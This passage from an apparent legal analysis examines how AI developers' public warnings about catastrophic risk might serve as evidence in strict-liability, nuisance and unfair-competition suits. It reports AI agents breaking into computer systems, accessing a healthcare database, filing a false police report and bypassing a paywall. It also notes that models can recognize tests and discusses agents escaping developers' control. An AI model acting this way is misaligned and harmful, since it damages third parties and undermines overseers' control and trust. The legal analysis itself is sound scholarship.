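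*Indiana Harbor* discusses one risk that care could not remove and one that it could. The balloonist in *Guille* was liable without any carelessness, since in 1822 nobody could steer a balloon to a precise landing. In Posner's phrase, "the technology of care in ballooning was insufficiently developed". The toxic chemical in *Indiana Harbor* escaped from a tank car with a broken lid on its outlet. Proper care of the car could have prevented the leak, so Posner saw no reason to go beyond negligence.

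A plaintiff suing an AI developer wants to show that even careful developers cannot reliably control a frontier model, just as a careful balloonist in 1822 could not reliably steer. Some of the developers' statements come close to conceding this, and others flatly deny it.

| Statement | What it implies about careful development | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: no plan yet to align superintelligence | Care would not be enough for such a system | The system doesn't exist |
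| Marks: nothing can "robustly align" AI | Care is not fully reliable even now | No indication of how often failure hurts anyone |
| Anthropic's S-1: it may be unable to assess or mitigate risks | Its safeguards might fall behind | Applies only if capabilities outrun safety work |
| Anthropic's S-1: insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | A loss could be enormous | Doesn't show that care would fail to prevent it |
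| Anthropic's system card: misalignment risk is "low" | Little danger remains in this model | No number, and models can recognize tests |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | The remaining danger is acceptable | OpenAI was judging its own product |

Statements by the companies would be better evidence than either researcher's posts. When OpenAI announced its "superalignment" team in July 2023, it conceded that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, which might matter to a jury in a negligence case. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* cites a letter that Anthropic's policy team sent to California lawmakers about an earlier AI safety bill. In it, the team described AI safety as "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research".

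Weil cleverly uses the letter to make a different point from Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that the state shouldn't write detailed safety rules so early, and proposed that a developer should share liability if its precautions fell short of best practices and this contributed to a catastrophe. Weil answers that if best practices are still a research question, a developer could follow all of them and still release a model that someone uses to shut down a city's power grid, which is very nearly the definition of residual risk. A developer can reply that "nascent" described the field at the time of the letter and that the field has since matured. It would then have to explain why Marks thought in September 2026 that nothing robust existed.

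#### When "low" is not a denial

The calculation can also be applied to the developers' reassuring statements. Anthropic's "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 is the most direct denial in the developers' own documents, because it concerns one existing model with its safeguards in place. But if the harm in question is extinction, a risk of one in a million a year is low by any ordinary standard and still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people. To deny a highly significant risk, "low" would have to mean something like one in a hundred million (80 expected deaths), and no test of a chatbot could establish a figure that small. The developer would say that the rating covers lesser disasters too and, correctly, that a number of expected deaths calculated from the word "low" is not serious evidence.

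OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards made Astra safe enough to release has a different limitation, because a developer can find the remaining danger acceptable without finding it insignificant. Every responsible blaster thinks the risk left after his precautions is worth taking, and the law still makes him pay for the harm he causes.

The insurance warning is the hardest statement to classify because it is only indirect evidence about whether care can remove the risk. If insurers refused to cover even the most careful developer, that would suggest they didn't trust precautions to contain the risk, but Anthropic didn't claim in its warning that they had refused for that reason.

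#### Whether holding back counts as care

The test of whether care can remove a risk only makes sense if "care" means precautions taken while doing the activity. If it included not doing the activity at all, a developer could always remove the danger by not releasing the model, and the claim would fail. The same reasoning would excuse blasters, who can always choose not to blast. Weil gives the example of an SUV accident, where a court deciding negligence looks at whether the driver was speeding or texting, not at whether he needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip.

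The line between taking care and doing less of an activity is less clear for AI than for driving. Weil told AXRP that a developer who saw a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in releasing a system should wait, perhaps six months, until researchers had better tools for understanding it. Waiting could count as doing less of a dangerous activity, or equally as an ordinary precaution, like letting concrete set before removing the supports. A developer that has delayed models in the past will find it awkward to argue that delay is unreasonable, but if delay counts as reasonable care, it can argue that only careless developers create the risk. No court has had to draw this line for AI.

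### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly not an activity of common usage because it takes enormous computing power, so whether § 20 applies depends on the first condition. He thinks the evidence supports that condition because reasonable care may not reduce the risk of catastrophic misalignment or misuse below a highly significant level.

Weil also concedes in his paper that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and not the likely result of "a mechanical application of existing doctrine". But he thought courts should take that step if they became convinced that advanced AI systems pose a significant risk of human extinction, and that doing so would fit the reasons for having the category. He quoted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum to object to a critic's claim that even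 he thought it "super unlikely" that advanced AI would fit the legal definition.

Developers' statements are relevant to the "if" in this argument. Weil cites the 2023 extinction statement to show that the developers' own leaders recognize the risk he wants the law to address. The statement may help persuade a judge to take his premise seriously, but it doesn't make the legal step any smaller.

Simons uses surgery to show how far practice can depart from the text of § 20. Some kinds of surgery very often cause serious harm even when the surgeon does everything right, yet courts almost always judge doctors by negligence. This is largely because patients choose surgery for their own benefit, whereas people hurt by a runaway agent did not choose the risk. Still, a developer could cite surgery to argue that a large residual risk has never been enough by itself for strict liability.

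The reasons behind the category don't all favor Weil, either. One of them, according to Simons, is that the defendant keeps the benefits of a risky activity while its neighbors bear the danger. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, so a developer can argue that the benefits are widely shared. Simons warns that this kind of argument could defeat the whole doctrine, since everyone benefits a little from cheap construction and therefore from blasting. He would look at who gets the distinctive benefit, which for frontier AI might be the developer's shareholders or the public.

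Weil argues more broadly that if a developer pays only when a plaintiff proves carelessness, it has no reason to worry about dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Having to pay regardless would push it to look for ways to prevent them, and its expertise makes it better placed to do so than a regulator. He contrasts AI with nuclear power, where engineers know how to make plants safe and a government can write effective rules.

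A legislature could make the argument over § 20 unnecessary. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law under which a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares frontier AI with blasting and calls it highly risky "even with safeguards in place". Victims suing under such a law would not have to prove that, so they would not need anyone's percentage estimate. Two deaths fall far below the threshold, so the hospital patients whose monitors an agent switched off might still need one, unless the attack counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

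### Ramakrishnan's doubts

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence as the main basis for suits against developers. He teaches law at Yale and wrote the 2024 article on tort law with van der Merwe and Anderljung. He favors negligence partly because it takes better account than strict liability of "the externalized benefits of risky activity", meaning benefits to people who don't pay for them. If a developer has to pay for all the harm its models cause but collects only part of the value they create, strict liability may discourage work that is worth its risks.

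That argument is close to factor (f) of the old test, value to the community. A plaintiff would tell a judge applying § 20 that the drafters have already rejected it, but a developer in California can still make it directly.

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove in the cases that most resemble the warnings. If a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, he would let the plaintiff go to the jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Courts already use a similar rule for products that malfunction. Under his rule, the family of a patient who died because an AI agent broke into a hospital could win without showing that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, so statements about extinction would matter much less to their case. No court has adopted the rule for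 AI, so for now a plaintiff would be wise to plead both negligence and abnormally dangerous activity.

Ramakrishnan also thinks liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society depends on them to find, and he calls it "in certain respects perverse" as the only way of governing AI. Using candid remarks as evidence adds to that effect, because a researcher who describes an unsolved problem in public may be helping a future plaintiff. He proposes regulation that gives the government, or credibly neutral outsiders, the power to check that developers are looking for dangers. Weil wants tort law at the center instead, but in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* he discusses the limits of paying for harm after the fact and other policies that might fill the gaps.

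### Why the plaintiff will still need an expert

Defense lawyers will say that a company's own words can't replace expert proof, and on this part of the test their argument is strong. The sandblasting plaintiff in *Anderson v. Marathon* lost because he hadn't shown that the danger remained despite precautions. In another case that Illinois Courts cites, the plaintiff didn't allege enough facts to show that storing highly flammable chemicals in a particular warehouse was abnormally dangerous. A plaintiff suing over a language model will also need specific facts to show that it is abnormally dangerous.

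It is common knowledge that blasting is dangerous even when done carefully. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), the defendants had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage. The garage owner didn't try to prove carelessness, and New York's highest court held, without needing to cite a study, that blasting involves a substantial risk "no matter the degree of care exercised". A judge has no such common knowledge about training AI models, and an executive's remark isn't a substitute for it, because the remark contains a conclusion without the facts behind it.

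The plaintiff can partly answer this with *Lashley v. Koerber* (1945), a malpractice case in which the California Supreme Court let a patient rely on her doctor's own admission that he should have taken an X-ray, in place of expert testimony. But the doctor was talking about a decision he had made, in a field with settled standards. Marks's remark about the methods his field has today is fairly similar, while a chief executive's estimate of the odds of disaster is very different. No court appears to have decided whether a developer's statements alone could prove that reasonable care leaves a highly significant risk, so a plaintiff would be rash to rely on them alone.

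The plaintiff's sensible course is to hire an expert and base her testimony on test results, incident reports and published research on why current safeguards fail. Weil expects both sides to call experts at the damages stage anyway. The public statements are then most useful for cross-examining the developer's expert if he testifies that a careful company has the risk under control. The plaintiff's lawyer can ask him whether he knows of a method for controlling the risk that the company's own head of alignment science doesn't.

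## Lawsuits that have relied on the statements

Plaintiffs have quoted developers' warnings in court since at least 2023, mostly while asking a judge to halt or slow AI development. Because these plaintiffs seek a different remedy, their suits are only a partial guide to how courts would treat the warnings in an injured person's suit for damages.

| Suit | Court | Main claims | What the plaintiffs want |
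|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users v. OpenAI and Microsoft, June 2023 | Federal court, Northern California | Misuse of personal data | Temporary freeze; a compensation fund |
| Hawaii resident v. OpenAI, 2025 | Federal court, Hawaii | Product liability, failure to warn, negligent design, public nuisance | Pause on ChatGPT in Hawaii |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman, June 2026 | Florida state court | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, breach of duty of care | Orders about marketing and children's data; later, limits on new models |
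| Eight states v. OpenAI, October 2026 | Several courts | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others | Penalties; limits on self-improving models |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers, November 2026 | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition, including public nuisance | Freeze on more capable models |

### The suits of 2023 and 2025

The 2023 class action was mainly about privacy. Its anonymous plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had trained its models on personal information from millions of people without their consent. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*, they also accused the company of disregarding a "catastrophic risk to humanity" and quoted Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world as evidence.

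The plaintiffs compared AI development to boarding a plane that "over half of the surveyed AI experts" thought had at least a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. They seem to have been referring to the 2022 AI Impacts survey, but its 10% figure came from a narrower question about losing control of AI, which also covered disasters short of extinction.

The plaintiffs wanted to freeze commercial access and development until OpenAI took steps such as setting up an independent council to approve uses of its products. They also wanted safety measures to stop the technology "from surpassing human intelligence and harming others". Little of this would have helped someone whose data OpenAI had taken. The plaintiffs dropped the case in September 2023, so no judge ruled on the catastrophe allegations.

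Another group of plaintiffs filed a very similar complaint that month. In May 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed that case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. He objected that the complaint was nearly 200 pages long and full of policy grievances that a federal court couldn't resolve. A court could react the same way to an injured person's complaint if more of its pages are about human extinction than about the injury.

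Tam Hunt, who lives in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in 2025 and explained why in the Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He cited Altman's 2015 remark and the 2023 extinction statement, which Altman signed. He also conceded that Altman "was probably joking" in 2015, a concession OpenAI could have quoted in its defense.

Hunt also used OpenAI's statements to define the order he wanted. He asked for a pause that would last only until OpenAI adopted measures it had itself called for, such as spending 20% of its computing resources on safety research, as it had earlier pledged. A judge who granted that request wouldn't have had to invent a safety standard. But abandoning a voluntary pledge isn't necessarily illegal, and Hunt would still have had to prove one of his four claims.

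OpenAI first responded that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Federal courts refuse to decide a dispute if the Constitution gives it to another branch of government or if no workable legal standard exists. The argument has some force against a plaintiff who wants to keep a product out of a whole state until its maker adopts a better safety policy. It is much weaker against someone seeking damages for an injury, since judges and juries routinely decide whether companies must pay for harm their products caused.

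An injured person who asks a judge to classify frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous could still face a version of the argument. The ruling would affect every developer in the state, so a judge may think legislators should decide.

### Florida and the eight states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on June 1, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration*. The state's central claim is that OpenAI deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe although it had helped school shooters, given guidance on self-harm and addicted children.

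Florida alleges in the complaint published by its Attorney General that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". The state wants to hold Altman personally liable for reckless and willful conduct. Among other things, it asks the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance and stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

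In a deception case, a company's public statements about risk can help either side. If Altman told an audience that AI might mean "lights out" for humanity while OpenAI's advertising called ChatGPT safe, Florida can cite the contrast as evidence of deception. OpenAI can answer that it was hardly hiding the danger if its chief executive was discussing it in public. Its better answer is that Altman was describing future systems and the advertising was about the current product.

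Florida went further in September, requesting an order to stop OpenAI from building new models without outside supervision. The request was still pending when the nonprofits sued in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until they had more safeguards. He added that OpenAI wanted state policies to cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

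Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the pause came after Florida's filing. In the Hindustan Times version, only Pusateri's statement came after the filing. The difference matters for the argument that lawsuits make developers slow down.

OpenAI can also use the pause to argue against the order Florida wants, because a judge has less reason to forbid something the company has already stopped doing. Florida would reply that OpenAI can restart at any time.

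Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

The second request doesn't match the alleged harm very well. Judges usually try to fit an injunction to the wrong that the plaintiff has proved, and a chatbot that gives a teenager advice on self-harm isn't improving itself. The condition would also be hard to meet, because OpenAI conceded in 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. An order that lets it proceed only once it can "ensure" alignment might therefore work as a ban for years. Both sides could cite the concession, the states to argue that the order is needed and OpenAI to argue that it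 is impossible to meet.

### The nonprofits' complaint of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the suit that relies most heavily on the warnings. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI (the company and its foundation) and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies.

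Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs begin by describing the Hugging Face break-in, then four smaller episodes in which agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, filed a false report with the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The press reports they cite attribute the library and healthcare episodes to OpenAI's systems and the other two to Anthropic's. The opening pages give no comparable example for Google, Meta or SpaceX.

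The plaintiffs then cite the executives' statements to argue that the incidents are "just the beginning". They include several statements that are not usually cited, and these vary in quality.

- **OpenAI.** Besides Altman's 2015 remark and blog post, they quote a 2016 *New Yorker* profile in which he said he prepared for survival partly because AI might attack people. OpenAI existed by then, so the profile avoids the problem with the earlier two, though Altman's survival kit was hardly company business.
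- **Anthropic.** They quote Amodei's 25% and add that "this threat" includes a large-scale biological attack. Their source for the addition is a news report from July 2023, more than two years before he gave the figure on stage at Axios, so they have joined two separate statements.
- **SpaceX.** They quote Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and warning of "civilization destruction" in April 2023. He ran SpaceX on both dates but hadn't yet announced xAI, so SpaceX can say that he wasn't talking about its business.
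- **Google.** They cite a Google DeepMind paper from 2025 on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks), which warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". This is better evidence against Google than a signature on a one-sentence statement, since the company's own researchers wrote it.
- **Meta.** They quote Mark Zuckerberg on the need for "making sure humanity maintains control over superintelligence". That is a mild remark, but it shows that Meta's chief executive had considered the danger.

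The Zuckerberg quotation is useful as evidence against Meta because the company's leaders didn't sign the 2023 statement. Meta can answer with his post of August 10, 2026, quoted by Athrappully (2026), in which he rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. But he was arguing about who should control AI, and didn't deny that it might be dangerous.

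The plaintiffs also quote former employees. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, warned in October that the risks are "much larger, for example, than a single nuclear power station melting down", according to Common Dreams. His comparison would help a plaintiff relying on the Second Restatement's comment about nuclear explosions, but he seems to have made it after leaving OpenAI. If so, it isn't OpenAI's statement under the hearsay rules.

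Some of the sourcing is careless. The plaintiffs take Altman's 2015 remark from a Stanford institute's 2024 article, Amodei's 25% estimate from a Yahoo News page, and the DeepMind warning from a press report on the paper. The 2023 complaint, Hunt's article and this complaint each word Altman's remark slightly differently. The plaintiffs will need the recordings and the paper itself if the case reaches trial.

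The plaintiffs also rely on the second amendment to Anthropic's S-1, which Anthropic filed two days before they sued. They say Anthropic stated in it that a catastrophic incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. They quote Anthropic on the scale of the harm but paraphrase the part about insurers, so Anthropic's lawyers will check the paraphrase against the filing.

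#### The unfair-competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice counts as unlawful if it breaks some other law, and plaintiffs can often rely on the other law even if it gives them no right to sue directly. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

1. letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
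2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Only the fourth describes something plainly illegal when a person does it. For the rest, the plaintiffs have to find a law or policy that the practice violates. Athrappully reports that they invoke California's policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, keeping businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorized access.

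The first sounds like the policy behind SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The developers will say the legislature let only the attorney general seek penalties under SB 53, and that private groups can't get around this by relabeling a violation as unfair competition. The plaintiffs can answer that they aren't asking for penalties. A bigger difficulty for them is that SB 53 regulates how companies develop frontier models and assumes they will continue to develop them.

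A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must prove that it lost money or property. This explains why the nonprofits allege, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the organization didn't spend the money merely to bring the lawsuit.

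Under the law, private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction and recover money the defendant took from them, but they can't get damages. A judge decides the case without a jury, so there is no risk that the word "extinction" will inflame jurors.

#### Public nuisance and the developers' knowledge

Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. A private plaintiff can ordinarily sue over a public nuisance only if it injured her in some special way. The nonprofits probably put their nuisance theory inside an unfair-competition claim partly to avoid that rule. Plaintiffs had already combined the two in a suit against Exxon over plastic waste, described in a 2025 decision of the Northern District of California.

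Nuisance has an advantage over § 20 for incidents like those in the complaint. Nobody was physically hurt when an agent read a database or filed a false police report, so § 20's strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities probably wouldn't cover those incidents, but nuisance might cover them as interference with the use of property.

The theory, as Platkin summarizes it in the press release printed by the Orlando Advocate, is that the developers cause a nuisance by "knowingly developing and deploying AI systems that pose catastrophic risk". The word "knowingly" comes from California cases about companies that sell dangerous products. The leading case is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), which concerned lead paint.

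Ten cities and counties sued former makers of lead paint on the public's behalf. The trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. The California Court of Appeal upheld their liability because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous there. Merely making a defective product or failing to warn about it would not have been enough. The court limited the remedy to homes built before 1951 because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted indoor lead paint after that.

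The proof included the companies' own words, such as a 1900 in-house Sherwin-Williams publication describing white lead as a deadly poison that accumulates in the body. The plaintiffs in the AI suit have far more such material, much of it addressed to the public. Because they are using the statements to prove what the AI companies knew, they can also avoid many of the hearsay problems an injured person would face in offering them to prove the danger.

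This makes knowledge more important in a California nuisance claim than under § 20, where it is enough that the developer should have foreseen the risk. The nonprofits repeatedly allege knowledge, for instance by claiming that the defendants know there is "no reliable method" to control their systems. Marks's remark that nothing can "robustly align" AI supports that allegation against Anthropic.

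*ConAgra* is a weaker precedent on two other points. The paint makers knew that lead poisons people, whereas an executive who puts the chance of disaster at 25% knows only that it might happen. The paint also did its damage in the use that the companies advertised, but no developer advertises its agents for breaking into government databases.

The plaintiffs can partly answer the second objection with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was running the agents involved, so it contributed more directly to the harm than a company whose product had left the factory decades earlier. The plaintiffs have no similar answer for a pathogen that a customer might make.

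Judges are also reluctant to forbid a nuisance that hasn't happened yet unless the harm is close to certain. The plaintiffs describe past incidents and a future catastrophe, and they need the developers' statements to connect the two. A judge could accept that the incidents were a nuisance and order better containment of agents during tests, without accepting that the next model will cause a disaster.

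#### Blaming the model

The nonprofits also cite AB 316, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. For example, if a developer's agent shut down a hospital's monitors, the developer couldn't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent made its own decision.

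AB 316 bars the defense that an AI agent's independence excuses its developer, but it doesn't make the developer liable. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, and may still argue that someone else was partly at fault. A developer could therefore claim that nobody could have anticipated what its agent did. An injured person would then cite the developer's earlier warnings about agents escaping control to rebut that claim.

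The law may fit the nonprofits' suit less well than it would fit an injury case, because its text concerns harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into other people's computers, and the nonprofits' loss is money they chose to spend in response.

#### The order and the response

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to bar the developers from building or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on November 12, 2026, and from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

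Neither would be easy to enforce. For the first, a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that writes better code but knows less biology, or for an update that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. The second is clearer in principle, but the developers already use AI in much of their research, and telling whether it is assisting with a project or directing it would take constant supervision. The order would also leave every developer outside the suit, including those in China, free to continue.

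Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but considers the case for this particular injunction much harder to make. He objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding as an inability to control. Nobody can predict everything an aircraft or a medicine will do, but society permits both because people can test, monitor and limit the risks. His objection is sound against the allegation that the models are "black boxes", but weaker where the plaintiffs can quote a developer doubting that its tests and limits work.

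California judges can also decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if granting one would draw them into complex economic policy. The developers could point, for example, to SB 53, the voluntary White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, and a new Congress whose incoming Democratic majority has stressed the need to regulate AI. OpenAI made a similar argument in Hawaii.

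Meanwhile, the developers are defending a suit that makes the opposite complaint. Tanaka (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*, reports that four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI progress at paying customers' expense. The executives publicly agreed that month that they should "pace the frontier", which is the kind of evidence such a claim needs. A developer therefore can't safely answer the nonprofits by promising a joint slowdown with its rivals, though a court order would at least protect it from accusations of collusion.

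Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond to reporters. Bot Mutiny reported on November 13 that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

The developers will probably respond first with a demurrer, a motion arguing that the plaintiffs would have no case even if everything they allege were true. The court would rule on whether the legal theories are viable without deciding whether the warnings are accurate.

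If the case survives, the developers' formal answers may contain no binding admissions. In California state court, a defendant can usually answer an unsworn complaint by denying all of it in one sentence, so OpenAI might never have to respond separately to the paragraph about Altman.

### The damages suits and the untested claim

People who say that a chatbot injured them or killed a relative have sued for damages, but on other legal theories. A California judge has grouped many of the claims against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which lets one judge manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping, but two plaintiffs opposed it: Matthew Raine, whose teenage son killed himself, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. Because Altman is personally a defendant, it would matter less that his 2015 remark predates OpenAI.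 But most of what he has said about the end of the world has little to do with how ChatGPT talks to a person in distress.

Some of the damages suits plead "strict liability", but on a different theory from § 20. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* describes a proposed class action by people whose childhood photographs Grok allegedly turned into sexual images. Their strict liability claim is for a design defect.

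None of the suits described here is reported to allege an abnormally dangerous activity. The nonprofits come closest by alleging that there is no reliable method of control. But they need that allegation to prove a nuisance and justify a freeze, and a judge could rule for them without deciding how much risk would remain if everyone used reasonable care. A judge could also rule against them because a freeze is too drastic, without doubting anything the executives said.

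The suit could still help a later plaintiff who wants damages. If the judge found after a trial that Anthropic had no reliable way to control its agents, and the judgment depended on that finding, California courts might not let Anthropic dispute the finding again if an injured person sued. The injured person could use the finding only against a developer that was a party to the first case, and would still have to prove that one of those agents caused the injury.

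## How developers can answer: disclaimers, context and quieter later statements

No developer has yet had to explain its warnings to a jury, and it would have only a few explanations to choose from. It could say that the speaker was giving a personal opinion, joking, lobbying for regulation, marketing the product, or describing systems that somebody else might build one day. The most tempting explanation, that the company never meant what it said, would probably hurt its case the most. A developer can also choose its words more carefully from now on.

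### Explaining a statement already made

A developer that calls a remark personal is mainly arguing that it doesn't count as the company's, and this argument will seldom succeed if the speaker was chief executive at the time. Whether a developer can dismiss a remark as a joke depends on what else the speaker said. Even if Altman's audience laughed at his remark in 2015, he published a serious blog post about the same danger that year, so calling the remark a joke would not explain away his opinion.

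The argument about other people's systems is better, and Anthropic's S-1 gives it some support. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned that an incident "involving any frontier AI" could hurt its business even if its own models were not at fault. But a plaintiff would quote that passage alongside Anthropic's statement that developing highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm", which Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026).

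A developer might also say that its executives were trying to get governments to act, and that people who want a law emphasize what happens without one. This is a respectable argument under § 20, because a danger that regulation would remove may also be one that reasonable care would remove. The plaintiff will ask what the company did in the meantime. Reuters points out that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. She can say that he either didn't believe the essay or believed it and went ahead anyway. Anthropic would answer that he had asked the whole industry to coordinate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's S-1 as promising outside evaluators but no slowdown by Anthropic alone, which is consistent with that answer.

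### The argument that it was all hype

Developers who argue that their extinction warnings were marketing can cite some of the industry's harsh critics. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* collected reactions to the 2023 statement. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, said it misdirected public attention toward what suits the companies' "narrative and business model". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said it looked like a "media stunt" that made the technology seem far more powerful than it is and drew attention away from harms the technology was already doing.

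Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, develops this idea by comparing AI companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. AI companies, he argues, do the reverse and fill the debate with warnings of future dangers. This makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and makes the companies look like the only people able to control what they have made. He notes that earlier American and European policy papers on AI risk didn't mention the collapse of society, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement while praising the industry's voluntary rules.

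His evidence concerns timing and who benefited. It doesn't show what the executives believed, and he says only that his account of their thinking is the likelier one. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may also have led officials to start worrying about more powerful systems. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement as prominent academics and were not obviously advertising anything. A warning can also be sincere and still help a company's business.

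Critics who call extinction talk a distraction could hurt a developer's defense if they testified as its experts. On cross-examination, they would probably add that such talk distracts from injuries like the plaintiff's.

The company's own denials are a bigger obstacle. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* (2025), Amodei responded to the charge of "safety theater" by saying that some of his claims could be verified already, that others depended on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt". The article acknowledges that talk of doom has helped Anthropic's brand, but doubts that any company would arrange for its alignment lead to announce, a few weeks before a share offering,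 that there was no plan.

A developer that still argued that its warnings were hype would be telling the court that it had misled the public, its recruits and perhaps Congress. That invites a deception claim in place of the one it was trying to defeat. The puffery defense, which excuses vague sales talk such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town, is for sellers accused of deceiving buyers. A warning that a product might kill everyone is unlike ordinary sales talk, and the defense doesn't stop a jury from hearing the words as evidence of something else.

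Courts can also hold a party to a position that won it an earlier ruling, under a doctrine called judicial estoppel. If OpenAI defeated Florida's deception claim by arguing that Altman had been frank about the danger, a later judge might not let the company argue that he had exaggerated.

The developer's better answer is that the speaker was sincere but guessing. This admits no dishonesty, challenges the statement at its weakest point, and lets the company present evidence of what it did about its fears.

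"We told everyone that nobody could control this" is a poor defense to a claim that the company should not have released the model. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that argued it was unable to reduce the risk of egregiously dangerous behavior would "invite a punitive damages award". He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case, the developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions. When Matthew Raine sued over his son's suicide, for example, OpenAI answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release. A plaintiff can then use the warnings to ask how thorough the testing could be if the company's researchers say their methods are unreliable.

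### What a disclaimer can do

Rule 801(d)(2) covers a party's statements whether or not the party meant to admit anything. If a driver says after a collision, "This isn't an admission, but I never saw the red light," the first half of the sentence does nothing to keep out the second. Likewise, a developer that adds "nothing here is an admission of liability" to a system card does not change the card's status as evidence.

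A disclaimer that a statement is not an admission helps when a rule of law supports it. Under Rule 408, an offer to settle a disputed claim is inadmissible to prove that the claim is valid, so a denial of liability in a settlement agreement mostly restates the rule. Drug companies must report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency's regulations let a company deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused the problem. An AI executive speaking on a podcast isn't settling a claim, and no comparable regulation covers the executive's remarks.

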